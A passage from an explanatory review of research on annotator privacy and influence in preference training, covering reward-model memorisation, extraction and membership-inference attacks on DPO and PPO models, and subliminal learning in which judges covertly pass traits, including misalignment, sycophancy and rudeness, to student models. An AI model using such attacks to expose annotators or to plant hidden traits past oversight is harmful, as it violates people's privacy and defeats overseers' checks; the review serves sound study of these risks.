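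An annotator who disagrees with the crowd therefore leaves only a limited trace. The reward model can store her choice as an exception while still applying the majority's preference to new answers. Similarly, the reward models predicted that people would prefer longer answers and answers that complied with a request, and had to memorise the cases where someone chose a short answer or a refusal.

#### People from a second recruitment wave

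In Community Alignment, annotators' characteristics were the second most important group of features, mostly because the reward models did much worse on unseen choices by people whose education had ended at secondary school or earlier. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second recruitment wave, which the dataset's creators ran to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their command of English or in the topics they discussed.

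They conclude that the reward models memorised this trait from the users' prompts and preferences. There is good evidence that these people's data were unusual, but the conclusion may go too far. Each training set left out only a fifth of the annotators, so it would normally still have included most of the second wave. If the reward models had learned what the group had in common, they should have predicted the missing members' choices fairly well. They didn't, which suggests that they stored many of the group's choices individually. It's also unclear whether education or something about the recruitment made the difference, since the two almost coincide.

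#### Contested topics

The researchers also looked for features that distinguished pairs of answers by how well the reward models predicted them before and after training. In PRISM, the pairs with middling results both times typically contained politically charged answers to controversial questions. People with different views would prefer different answers to these questions. The reward models therefore seem to have had some trouble fitting people's choices where annotators' values are most likely to differ, even after training on those choices.

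#### How far the results reach

These experiments used a reward model with only 1 billion parameters. A smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave closely correlated results and the same conclusions, with slightly more memorisation. But Verhoeven and colleagues don't extend their claims to models above 10 billion parameters.

The training differed from normal practice in two ways that affect memorisation. The models went through the data three times, although they predicted new choices best after one pass, and the extra passes increase memorisation. But the researchers trained only a small add-on to each model, which earlier work suggests reduces it.

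Each pair was missing from only five training sets, so the estimates for single pairs are noisy. The SHAP results show that strong preferences are associated with high memorisation, but they can't establish that one causes the other.

In Verhoeven and colleagues' study, how strongly a reward model memorised a choice depended mostly on the choice and only a little on who had made it. They mention this among the limitations, but it is the most informative result for the nurse. Because they left out people rather than individual pairs, they had to consider whether they were measuring differences between people instead of differences between pairs. They judged this unlikely because memorisation varied much more among one person's pairs than from person to person.

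### From groups to individuals

There is direct evidence that reward models retain something about groups. In Community Alignment, reward models fitted the choices of people from the second wave much better after training on those choices than before. The nurse belongs to several groups, but a reward model hasn't necessarily learned what nurses or older people like. The studies of ratings suggest that age, gender, race and education poorly predict what any particular person will choose.

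There is evidence that individual annotators' choices affect a reward model, but not that it learns their tastes. Suppose the nurse made 800 comparisons. A reward model trained on them will predict those 800 choices better than one that wasn't, even if it learned only the right answer to each. To show that it had learned her taste, researchers would have to train one model on half her comparisons and another on none, then test both on the other half. If the first model predicted those choices better, and the improvement was larger for her than for her colleagues, it would have learned something about her.

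Orlikowski and colleagues ran a test of this kind on models that were given the identity of whoever was judging, and found clear improvements. Personalised reward models rely on the same effect. None of these studies ran the test for one person in an ordinary pooled reward model. Verhoeven and colleagues came closest. They trained reward models with and without each person's choices, but tested each model on the same choices they had added or removed.

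Even a clear trace of an annotator in the reward model would not prove that the policy had one, because the policy writes new answers. If the reward model has memorised that the nurse preferred one short answer, this affects the policy only if it also raises the scores of similar answers the policy writes. Otherwise the policy learns from the reward model's general rules, such as a preference for longer answers, and in these experiments those rules mostly came from the majority.

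## Can the examples annotators judged be recovered from the policy?

A policy almost never reproduces the examples annotators judged when it is trained through a reward model, but does so much more often when trained on them directly. But a policy can learn what annotators like without being able to repeat any of the text, so failing to recover the text is weak evidence about whether the policy learned their preferences.

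The most direct evidence about text comes from Pappu and colleagues at Google, who studied code completion, in which a model suggests the next piece of a program as someone writes it.

### An experiment with invented file paths

Pappu and colleagues needed text that a model could have learned from only one stage of training. They had a larger model, Gemini Ultra, write 6,554 short Python programs for cryptographic tasks, then divided the programs into two sets.

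The first set, 2,992 programs that open a file, tested whether personal information could leak. In 1,489 of them, the researchers replaced the file's location with one of 100 invented paths that looked personal, such as /User/MeganCollins/Documents/Research/ProjectX, so each path appeared in about 15 programs. They labelled these programs good and the other 1,503 bad, which taught the reward model to score personal paths highly. If the policy then wrote such paths, the reward would be the likely cause.

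The researchers used the other 3,562 programs to test whether a model could reproduce ordinary code. In each program, they picked a random line as the text to complete and labelled it good.

The researchers assigned the labels by rule instead of using annotators, so the labels don't reflect anyone's real tastes. The reward model learned from examples individually labeled good or bad instead of from comparisons. The experiment tests whether text can pass through a reward model.

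Much code is predictable, so a model can complete a line correctly without having memorised it. To allow for this, the researchers discarded very short lines and lines that resembled something else in the same program. They also gave each prompt to a control model that had never trained on these programs. An example counted as memorised only if the tested model reproduced it and the control model did not. This version of counterfactual memorisation takes less compute because it uses one control model for all the examples.

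To decide whether a completion matched the original, they used the normalised edit distance:

distance = number of single-character changes needed / length of the longer text

The Megan Collins path has 46 characters. A completion ending in ProjectY instead of ProjectX needs one change, so its distance is 1/46, or about 0.02. The researchers counted any distance up to 0.1 as a match, which for this path allows up to four changes.

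### What the models reproduced

For the main test, Pappu and colleagues took a 1.8-billion-parameter Gemini model that had not been trained on the programs and trained it by reinforcement learning, using a reward model that had been trained on them. The prompts came from the same programs, which gave the programs' text a good chance of passing from the reward model to the policy. The researchers also fine-tuned a model directly on the programs, and trained two Gemma models on them with IPO, the direct preference learning method.

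| Training method | Ordinary code memorised | Personal paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning with the reward model | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The reward model had learned about the personal paths. It gave high scores to programs that contained them and low scores to the others, while a reward model that had not trained on the programs scored both about the same. Yet the policy never reproduced a path. It probably never wrote one during training and so never received the high score, which is also why Tan and colleagues' made-up secrets did not get through GRPO.

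The 0.9% amounts to about 32 programs and may be too high. The control model had not been through reinforcement learning, which changes completions in many ways, so a few completions may have moved closer to the original line for reasons unrelated to the reward model's training data.

The IPO results come from different models, so the training method may not explain the whole gap between 0.9% and 18–19%. But IPO trains the policy on the text itself, as direct fine-tuning does, and the two gave similar results for ordinary code. The 0.6% for personal paths is harder to explain, because each path appeared in several programs and direct fine-tuning reproduced half of the paths. Direct preference learning evidently makes some kinds of text much easier to recover than others.

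Pappu and colleagues repeated parts of the study with a larger reward model, with Gemini Pro as the policy, and with other datasets. One was Anthropic's collection of human comparisons between chatbot answers, which is much closer to annotators' usual work than the Python programs are. In every setting, the policies memorised very few of the reward model's training examples. Annotators who deliberately mislabelled examples might have more effect, but they would probably have to corrupt a fairly large share of the data.

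### Text memorised before reinforcement learning

A policy may already have memorised an example when reinforcement learning starts. In a separate experiment, Pappu and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the programs, and it memorised 319 of the ordinary ones. They then trained it further with a reward model that had not been trained on them. The final policies still reproduced between 43% and 47% of the 319. That is less than half, although the researchers say that memorised examples survive in the majority of cases.

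A strong KL penalty helps to preserve memorised text during reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model reproduced personal paths in 54.8% of completions. After reinforcement learning, the rate was still 54.8% with the penalty coefficient beta at 0.5, but it fell to 46.8% at 0.1 and 12.6% at 0.005.

The penalty has the opposite effect on prompts that the policy first sees during reinforcement learning. A weaker penalty lets the policy adapt more closely to those prompts, so it memorises more of them. The risk was still low. With beta at 0.005, the policy memorised fewer than 0.5% of the prompts after 70 passes through them.

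The policy would therefore be much more likely to output a phone number that the retired nurse had put in an example answer than one that had been in an answer she compared.

The edit-distance test may miss some of what a model has memorised. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) recovered fine-tuning data from OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public. They gave the model only the markers that come before a user's first message, and it generated both a message and an answer. They then used embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) to look for the closest training example.

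In one case, the model wrote a multiple-choice question that differed from a training example mainly in its incorrect answer options. The two texts had an embedding similarity of 0.99 out of 1, but their similarity by edit distance was 0.70, below the 0.9 that corresponds to the code study's threshold. Barbero and colleagues estimate that matching characters would have undercounted the data they extracted by a factor of at least ten.

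The 0.9% for ordinary code could therefore leave out lines that the policy reproduced with small changes. This matters less for the personal paths, because a path with a different name wouldn't reveal the original name.

### Detecting that a comparison was in the data

Membership inference tests whether a model trained on a particular example, even if the model can't reproduce it. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed a test of this kind for comparisons. It uses the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to each answer:

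score = policy(chosen) / reference(chosen) − policy(rejected) / reference(rejected)

If training tripled the probability of the answer the nurse chose and halved that of the one she rejected, the score is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. For a comparison that wasn't in the data, both ratios will usually be closer to 1, so the score will be closer to 0.

The researchers measured success with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen training example scores higher than a randomly chosen outside example. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. The table shows their results for Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, on questions and answers from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more votes counts as preferred.

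| What the attacker tests | Supervised fine-tuning only | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Rejected answer | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Whole comparison | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

With DPO, the attacker could usually tell which comparisons had been in the data. With PPO, which uses a separate reward model, the attacker did little better than guessing. The PPO policy's answers also received higher rewards on average.

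DPO didn't always leak this much. In a second task, the models learned to write positive film reviews, and the preferred text was always the more positive one. For whole comparisons, the DPO versions of Mistral-7B and two other large models scored between 0.50 and 0.56, while four smaller GPT-2 models scored between 0.69 and 0.77. Mistral-7B could pick the preferred text more than 90% of the time after a fifth of one pass through the data. Once a model has learned a rule that predicts nearly every choice, memorising particular comparisons does little to improve its performance in training.

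If this explanation is right, DPO may expose unusual annotators more than typical ones, because the model has to memorise choices that break the general rule. Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models also memorised such choices.

The attacker in this test needs the full text of the comparison and exact probabilities from both models.

### Guessing which answer the annotator preferred

Sometimes the text is public and only the choice is secret. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, consider an attacker who already knows both answers and uses the trained policy to guess which one the annotator preferred. A policy that has learned what people generally like will help the attacker guess correctly even for comparisons it never trained on, so the researchers subtract that effect:

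memorisation advantage = gain on training comparisons − gain on new comparisons

The gain is how much preference training raises the attacker's success rate. If the rate rises from 55% to 75% on training comparisons and from 55% to 65% on new ones, the gains are 20 and 10 percentage points, and the advantage is the difference between them, 10 points.

Standard DPO gave an advantage of 9.8 points on Anthropic's human comparisons, 7.4 points on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, and 9.6 points on UltraFeedback, a dataset built with AI feedback. Jiang and colleagues compared DPO with versions designed to protect annotators' choices but did not test RLHF with a separate reward model.

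An attacker would need many of these guesses to learn anything about the nurse's taste. Suppose the attacker knows which 80 comparisons between plain and sympathetic openings were hers, and guesses each of her choices correctly 60% of the time. She picks the plain opening 88% of the time, so the attacker will guess "plain" in about 46 of the 80 comparisons. Random guessing would produce at least that many about one time in nine. With 800 such comparisons, the attacker would guess "plain" about 461 times, which would almost never happen by chance.

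### Traces in behaviour

More recent studies have looked for traces of the prompts used in reinforcement learning. These prompts were maths problems and other tasks with checkable answers, so the studies provide no direct evidence about human comparisons. But they show that a text-based test can miss an effect on behaviour.

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, mixed 64 maths problems into a set of 640 prompts and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, mainly rewarding correct final answers. They then tried to identify the 64 problems by how well the model predicted their written solutions. The AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing, compared with 0.91 on the same test after two passes of supervised fine-tuning.

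Reinforcement learning still affected the model's behaviour on those problems. Its accuracy on them rose from 14.1% to 17.0%, while its accuracy on 64 similar problems outside the training data fell from 13.2% to 8.8%. The gap grew from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points, although with so few problems the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 15.9 points.

*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether a problem was used in training. The test compares the model before and after reinforcement learning, measuring changes in how often it solves the problem and in the probabilities of the trained model's own answers. Across four maths training runs, its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.84, while tests based on the likelihood of text scored between 0.50 and 0.65. The new test worked best on problems where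 training had changed the success rate, and was close to guessing on problems the model could already solve reliably.

Liu and colleagues warn that their method does not directly extend to subjective preferences, because it needs a way to check whether an answer is right. Still, their results suggest caution about the low scores for PPO in Feng and colleagues' study. That test also relied on the probabilities of fixed answers, which PPO doesn't train on. The comparisons may have changed what the PPO policy wrote without noticeably changing the probabilities it gave those answers.

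The policy can also reproduce prompts word for word. Barbero and colleagues found that Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with PPO, repeated some of its reinforcement learning questions exactly. Training raised the probability of generating some questions from about 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, which surprised the researchers because PPO isn't designed to teach a model to generate its training prompts. They measured only questions from the training data, so part of the rise could reflect a general shift towards that style of question. The finding matters to annotators who write prompts, but not to those who only compare answers.

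### From one comparison to one person

All these tests look at single examples, but one annotator may supply hundreds. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that protecting each comparison separately is therefore not enough to protect the annotator.

The same reasoning applies to attacks, because an attacker can combine many pieces of weak evidence. Suppose a membership test has an AUROC of 0.52 for a single comparison. If the scores follow a normal distribution, training examples score about 0.07 standard deviations higher than other examples on average. An attacker who knows which 800 comparisons the nurse would have judged can average their scores. If the scores are independent, averaging shrinks the random variation by a factor of √800, or about 28, so the difference becomes about 2 standard deviations and the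 AUROC rises to 0.92.

This doesn't mean that the PPO policy in Feng and colleagues' study could have exposed the nurse. The model with no preference training scored 0.55, so the 0.52 for PPO is probably noise. One person's comparisons also resemble each other, so 800 of them provide less evidence than 800 independent ones would. But a result barely above chance on single comparisons doesn't rule out a successful attack on someone who made hundreds of them. None of these studies tried to detect a person from all their comparisons together, and Jiang and colleagues leave protection for whole users to future work.

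### Learning a preference without the text

One run in the code-completion study shows how a policy can learn from the reward model's data without reproducing it. When Pappu and colleagues set beta to 0.005, the policy ended up writing only "#", which begins a comment in Python. Between 40% and 50% of the lines in the ordinary programs were comments, and the researchers had labelled every chosen line as good. They suspect that the reward model had learned to associate comments with high scores, and that the weak KL penalty let the policy take this to an extreme.

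Although the data had completely changed this policy's behaviour, a verbatim test would find no memorised text in it, because a lone "#" doesn't match any of the original lines.

The researchers then trained a reward model on the file-path programs alone, kept the weak penalty, and still found no clear case of memorisation. A weaker penalty gives the reward model more influence, but the policy still has to write a path before it can get the high score. This is less of an obstacle for comments, because any model that writes code will sometimes begin one.

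The nurse's dislike of sympathetic openings resembles the comment sign more than the file path, because the policy already writes openings both with and without sympathy. But her influence would be much smaller than the comments' influence, since comments made up almost half of the lines and she is one annotator in forty.

Property inference suits this kind of learning better because it tries to discover statistical properties of the training data instead of particular examples. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) notes that a model's behaviour encodes such properties. An attacker might, for instance, sample many answers and count how many open with sympathy. But the paper proposes using DPO or GRPO as a defence, to move such proportions towards a chosen target, so a policy's answers after preference training may not match the data it learned from earlier.

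Pappu and colleagues suggest that, because the risk of memorisation is low, developers may be able to use sensitive data to train reward models. That is reasonable advice if the sensitive part is text, such as a phone number or a file path, but it doesn't follow if the sensitive part is the annotator's judgment, because a reward model is used to pass judgments on to the language model. Jiang and colleagues point out that someone's choices on politically charged prompts can reveal their beliefs.

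## Can scores carry a trait the scored text never mentions?

An AI judge with a favourite animal can shift a language model's preference towards that animal just by scoring lists of numbers. In reinforcement learning, though, the shifts are tiny and have appeared only when the two started as the same model. Nobody seems to have shown the same effect with a human annotator, such as the retired nurse passing on a love of gardening by comparing answers that have nothing to do with plants.

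### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a "student" model acquires a trait of a "teacher" model from data with no apparent connection to the trait. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026. According to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), they told GPT-4.1 to have a favourite, such as owls, and trained a student on number sequences that GPT-4.1 wrote. The student later mentioned the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Number sequences from a misaligned teacher also made a student produce harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

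The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student were the same model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) includes GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and two smaller open-weight models in its list of models where researchers have found it. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model, which would make the effect less general than it first seemed.

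In these experiments the student trained on text the teacher wrote, so the teacher resembles an annotator who writes demonstrations more than one who compares answers.

### A judge that picks between number lists

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, reversed the roles. A neutral student, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge was another copy of the same model, with a system prompt (a standing instruction) telling it that it loved cats, for example. The researchers scored each list by how much this instruction changed its probability:

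score = log P(list, from the cat-loving judge) − log P(list, from a neutral judge)

If the instruction raises a list's log-probability from −30.4 to −30.0, the list scores 0.4. For each sequence, the highest-scoring list became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer. Both judges give high probability to mostly the same lists, so without the subtraction, the cat-loving judge would mainly choose lists that are likely under any copy of the model.

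The researchers trained one student on the judge's choices, another on the same choices reversed, and a control on a neutral judge's choices. They then asked each student to pick its favourite from five animals, using 50 versions of the question. The table shows the results for DPO. The shifts are based on log-probabilities, but the paper gives no unit, so they can only be compared with one another. The last column shows how often the student trained on the judge's choices gave the target animal a higher probability than the student trained on the reversed choices did.

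| Judge's favourite | Shift from control, judge's choices | Shift from control, reversed choices | Gap | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 82% |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 96% |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 52% |

The judge clearly affected the students' preference for cats and lions but hardly affected their preference for pandas. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen lists, with the rejected lists as the reversed version, gave much smaller gaps, between 1.22 and 2.26. Magistrali and colleagues report that the effect can grow when the trained students write new lists for the judge and train again. With supervised fine-tuning, the gap for lions rose from 2.26 to 3.72, but with DPO the gap shrank for all three animals.

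AI judges in real pipelines usually give a verdict in words, so the researchers also asked the judge which of two lists better reflected its "inner preferences". They describe the results as weaker, but some went in the wrong direction. When the judge's favourite animal came only from the system prompt, the student trained on its choices gave that animal a higher probability than the reversed student did on 0% of the 50 questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. When the judge had also learned its favourite through fine-tuning, the figures were 2% for cats, 84% for lions and 62% for pandas.

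A result of 0 out of 50 is too consistent to be noise from the choice of questions. Something other than the judge's favourite animal must have moved the students' preferences, perhaps chance differences between training runs. The paper's margins of error cover only the choice of questions, so similar effects may have influenced the stronger results too.

All of these students trained directly on the lists, with no reward model or reinforcement learning.

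### Reinforcement learning from a judge's scores

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a judge model can pass a trait to a student model that receives only scores. They trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO. The student wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.14, with eight lists in each group, and the reward for each list was the log-probability the judge assigned to it. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model that was given a favourite animal through either a system prompt or fine-tuning. Lists that broke the rules, for instance by naming one of the animals, got the lowest score in their group.

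Two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals make 48 combinations, or cells. Two cells were excluded because the student wrote valid lists too rarely.

#### Paired runs

Reinforcement learning also changes a model's animal preferences for reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite. Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs, with the same starting weights and prompts, but with judges that loved different animals. For otters and beavers, they measured

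B = average of [log P("otter") − log P("beaver")] over 40 test questions

transfer = ½ × (change in B under the otter judge − change in B under the beaver judge)

In one cell, B fell by an average of 0.096 under the otter judge and 0.139 under the beaver judge. Both students moved towards beavers, but the otter judge's student moved less, so the transfer was about +0.02. Someone who looked only at the otter judge's student would have concluded that its judge had taught it to prefer beavers.

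Each cell had between 8 and 28 pairs of runs. Kim and Choi established transfer in 17 cells at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning that on average no more than about one in twenty of these findings should be false. An eighteenth cell just missed that level, at 5.6%. In all 18, the paired students differed on average in the direction of their judges' favourites. Six of these 18 cells used number lists, which could not contain an animal's name or any part of one.

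Some lists of invented words were less meaningless than intended. In one cell, 13–18% of the early lists contained words such as "squishy" and "slithery", which suggest slugs, one of the two animals in that cell. When the researchers excluded that cell, the other 17 still showed transfer.

Transfer averaged 0.035 in the 18 cells. Transfer is half the difference between the two students, so their ratios of the two animals' probabilities differed by a factor of e^0.07, or about 1.07. The researchers did not detect an effect in the remaining 28 cells, though a small one may exist.

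#### What in the scores carries the trait

Magistrali and colleagues had removed the preferences that all copies of the judge share. Kim and Choi left them in, although they accounted for 96–99.6% of the judges' effect. To find out whether the small remainder carried the trait, they divided each score into two parts:

reward = shared part + α × difference part

The shared part is the average of the two judges' scores, and the difference part is half the gap between them. Setting α to 1 gives the original reward, while setting it to 0 removes only the difference part. In the two cells tested, removing it reduced transfer from 0.073 to −0.034 and from 0.089 to 0.004, while the students moved about as far from their starting point as they did under the original reward.

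The result with α at 0 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both students in a pair get the same rewards and the expected difference between them is therefore zero by design. The test mainly confirms that the original difference did not come from a flaw in the measurement. Setting α to 2 should have increased the transfer, but the transfer rose to 0.118 in one cell and fell to 0.045 in the other. With only eight pairs of runs in each cell, neither change was statistically clear.

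The order of the scores is enough to carry the trait. When the researchers replaced each group's eight scores with fixed values from −3.5 to +3.5 according to rank, transfer went from 0.073 to 0.060 in one cell and from 0.089 to 0.095 in the other. The trait was therefore transferred with at most about 15 bits of information per group of eight lists. Annotators who rank answers give a reward model the same kind of information.

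### Four stages between the judge and the answer

Kim and Choi explain transfer as a chain of four stages, any of which can fail.

**Emission** is the stage at which the trait affects the judge's scores, and the researchers found it in 45 of the 46 cells. Judges tended to give higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. When scoring numbers, they favoured larger or smaller ones depending on the animal in the system prompt, but this preference was unrelated to the animals' real sizes.

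**Absorption** means that the judge happens to favour lists that also change the student's preference. Training on any list slightly changes the student's parameters, which can slightly change how it answers questions about animals. For a single training step,

change in B ≈ learning rate × sum over lists of (advantage × k)

Here k measures how strongly making a list more likely also raises B. Suppose k is +2 for list X and −2 for list Y. If the otter judge gives X an advantage 0.1 higher than the beaver judge does, and Y an advantage 0.1 lower, the sum differs by 0.1 × 2 + (−0.1) × (−2) = 0.4, so the otter judge's student leans more towards otters than the beaver judge's student does. If the otter judge gives both lists an advantage 0.1 higher, the effects cancel and the trait isn't passed on, even though it affected the scores.

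Across the 35 cells with the fullest data, absorption correlated with transfer at 0.49. Absorption is still far from a reliable predictor, since the cell with the highest absorption had a transfer of only 0.007.

**Transfer** is the build-up of these small pushes over 80 training steps. Both the student's lists and the lists that would move its preference change as it learns, so a helpful alignment between them can disappear or reverse. Within a pair of animals, differences between random seeds accounted for 96–98% of the variance in transfer, so we can learn almost nothing from a single pair of training runs.

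**Behaviour** is the last stage, in which the student has to give different answers. The researchers sampled answers in 12 cells and found a change in the chosen animal's rate in two of them. The changes were 0.47 and 0.86 percentage points, measured, as for transfer, as half the difference between the paired students' rates. Neither was statistically significant after correcting for the 12 tests.

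This is partly because a model can write an animal's name in several ways. In one cell, the sloth judge's student favoured sloths more than its partner did on the main measure, but not when the researchers measured the capitalised "Sloth", the form that would begin a direct answer.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with traits that matter more, using judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers and paired judges that liked polite, gentle or neutral ones. The experiment had 12 cells, each with 40 pairs of runs. After 80 steps, six cells showed transfer, but in two of them it ran opposite to the judge's preference. In one of those two, the student whose judge liked rudeness ended up leaning more towards politeness than its partner did. Kim and Choi used the students' answer probabilities to estimate that their choices shifted by at most one percentage point. They reasonably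 treat this as a safety risk, because an unwanted trait can pass to the student without appearing in the text or the judge's grading criteria, though the reversals make this a poor way to pass on anybody's values.

### Judges built on other models

Kim and Choi tested whether the judge has to match the student by having Qwen judge Llama and Llama judge Qwen. None of the 46 cells met their standard for transfer, and neither did any of 16 further tests with 8-billion-parameter judges, some from the student's own model family. Transfer across the 46 cells averaged about 0.002 with the swapped judges, compared with 0.016 when the judge came from the student's own model. The plausible range for the swapped judges is −0.001 to 0.005, so a small effect is still possible.

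The other models' scores reflected their favourite animals, and the students learned from those scores but did not absorb the animal preferences. The judges shared almost no preferences for particular lists, with correlations of at most 0.12 between the student's own judge and any other. Letters in the animal's name were a partial exception because every judge favoured them, but number lists had no equivalent feature.

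Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, found a way to get hidden traits across to different models. They start with an ordinary collection of comparisons and a system prompt that describes a trait. A model then scores each comparison by how much the prompt increases its preference for the chosen answer:

score = [log P(chosen) − log P(rejected)] with the prompt − [log P(chosen) − log P(rejected)] without it

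If the gap in log-probability is 2.0 without the prompt and 2.8 with it, the comparison scores 0.8. The researchers keep the highest-scoring comparisons and train a student on them without the prompt. Some students trained this way replied in a language absent from the data, and others took on a different persona. The same selected comparisons also worked on models with different architectures.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used this method to select 25,000 of 740,000 comparisons. Students trained with DPO on these comparisons became more sycophantic or misaligned, depending on the target trait, than students trained with DPO on a random selection.

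Lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain the theory behind the method. Most comparisons have little to do with the target trait, but almost every one leans slightly towards or away from it. Thousands that lean the same way can add up to a visible change. The same selection can work on another model if the two represent prompts and answers in roughly the same way.

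The two sets of results are compatible. Different models probably have much more in common when the data is whole sentences than when it is lists of numbers. The selection method also trains the student on the text itself. It searches a huge collection for the most useful 3% or so, whereas an ordinary judge has to score whatever the student writes.

### From AI judges to people

An annotator shares no weights with the policy, but the reward model trained on her choices may. For the nurse's love of gardening to reach the policy, the reward model would first have to learn it from her choices and then pass it on through its scores.

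Kim and Choi provide some evidence for the second step. Their fine-tuned judges resemble a reward model in that they started as the same model as the student and learned their favourites from examples of preferences. These judges passed on their favourite in 8 of 23 cells. However, they scored a list by its probability, which an ordinary reward model doesn't do. Larger judges from the same family failed, so the judge and student also need to match closely. InstructGPT would not meet this condition, because OpenAI trained its 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

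The first step is much more doubtful. In Kim and Choi's experiments, most of the judge's bias came from having an animal's name in the prompt, whatever the prompt said about it. Judges told "You hate X" had much the same preferences for larger or smaller numbers as judges told "You love X". The researchers trained students with both kinds of judge in six experimental conditions, and transfer appeared in three with the "hate" judge and five with the "love" judge. When two prompts named both animals in the same words and differed only in which one the judge liked, the difference between the judges' scores shrank to between a third and a half of its usual size, and most of what remained depended on the exact wording. The bias that reached the students was therefore largely a side effect of a word in the prompt, and a person's taste has no obvious equivalent to that.

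Kim and Choi also ran a version of the experiment that is closer to human annotation. They fine-tuned judges on comparisons that named both animals in the same words and differed only in which one was preferred. This is like training one reward model on the nurse's choices and another on those of a colleague who saw the same answers but disagreed. The judges learned the preference and applied it to new comparisons, but their transfer averaged −0.017 over three cells, while the original judges had averaged about +0.023 on the same seeds. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of fine-tuning examples also differed in structure, but it suggests that a reward model can learn someone's preference without passing it on through unrelated text.

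Aden-Ali and colleagues' work offers a better argument for extending the idea to people. Their theory requires only that the chosen answers lean consistently towards some trait, whether a person or a model chose them. If gardeners slightly prefer patient, practical answers, and the policy has learned from its training text that such answers go with an interest in gardening, the nurse's choices could nudge it towards that interest. But nobody selects her comparisons for their connection with gardening, so the lean would probably be very weak, and she is only one of forty annotators.

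### The nearest test with human raters

No published experiment seems to have followed the whole path from a person's judgments on unrelated text, through a reward model, to a trait in the policy. The closest is a small Stanford study of groups, the blog post *Subliminal Preference Transfer in LLMs*. The researchers took PRISM ratings from people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, and kept only conversations about neutral subjects. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of a 0.5-billion-parameter model on about 600 comparisons from each country.

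They then gave the models up to 2,556 questions from international opinion surveys and compared the models' answers with those of people in each country. If the scores had passed on the annotators' opinions, each model should have matched its own country unusually well. The US and UK models did so very slightly, and the Chilean and Mexican models did the reverse, but all four differences were small enough to be due to chance.

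The two models differed slightly in style. The US model used more colons and the UK model more question marks, and 3 of 22 measured features differed reliably between them. A classifier that tried to tell the two models' answers apart was right 52.7% of the time, with a spread of nearly 10 points between tests. The post describes this as slightly better than chance, but with that much variation the result could easily be chance. The style differences might also come from differences between the training runs, since the researchers trained only one model per country.

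A second account, *Do LLMs Learn Hidden Preferences from Neutral Feedback*, calls the work "purely preliminary and exploratory" and suggests that there may have been too little data to overcome the model's existing opinions. The study therefore can't rule out a small effect. It also had no reward model, and because it tested countries, it provides little evidence about any one rater.

A direct test for one annotator would be very expensive. If the transfer of a trait unique to the nurse shrank in proportion to her share of the team, it would be about 0.0009, compared with an average of 0.035 from a judge wholly devoted to one animal. Chance typically moves the result for a pair of runs by about 0.03, so detecting the nurse's trait would take roughly 9,000 pairs of training runs by the formula Kim and Choi use for the smallest effect they could reliably detect.

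## Do trained policies show the values and habits of their annotators?

Language models trained on different groups' ratings differ measurably, but the most direct experiment on this used DPO, which trains on the ratings without a separate reward model. Trained models also pick up odd habits from their rewards, such as a tendency to mention goblins, but nobody has traced one of these habits to a particular annotator.

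### Training on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. An uncensored 7-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, sometimes following an instruction such as to answer with empathy or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, which produced 27,375 ratings. The qualities included toxicity and emotional awareness, which is how well an answer considers the user's feelings.

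The researchers then used DPO to train seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time. The two groups in each comparison supplied the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers. The table's middle column comes from a regression that controls for people's other characteristics.

| Groups | How their ratings differed | How the trained models differed |
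|---|---|---|
| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives had 27% higher odds of rating an answer as more emotionally aware | Liberals' models scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness |
| White and Black participants | Black participants had 44% higher odds of rating an answer as more emotionally aware | White participants' models scored 4.7 points higher on emotional awareness |
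| Women and men | Men had 18% lower odds of rating an answer as more toxic | Women's models scored 3.4 points lower on toxicity |

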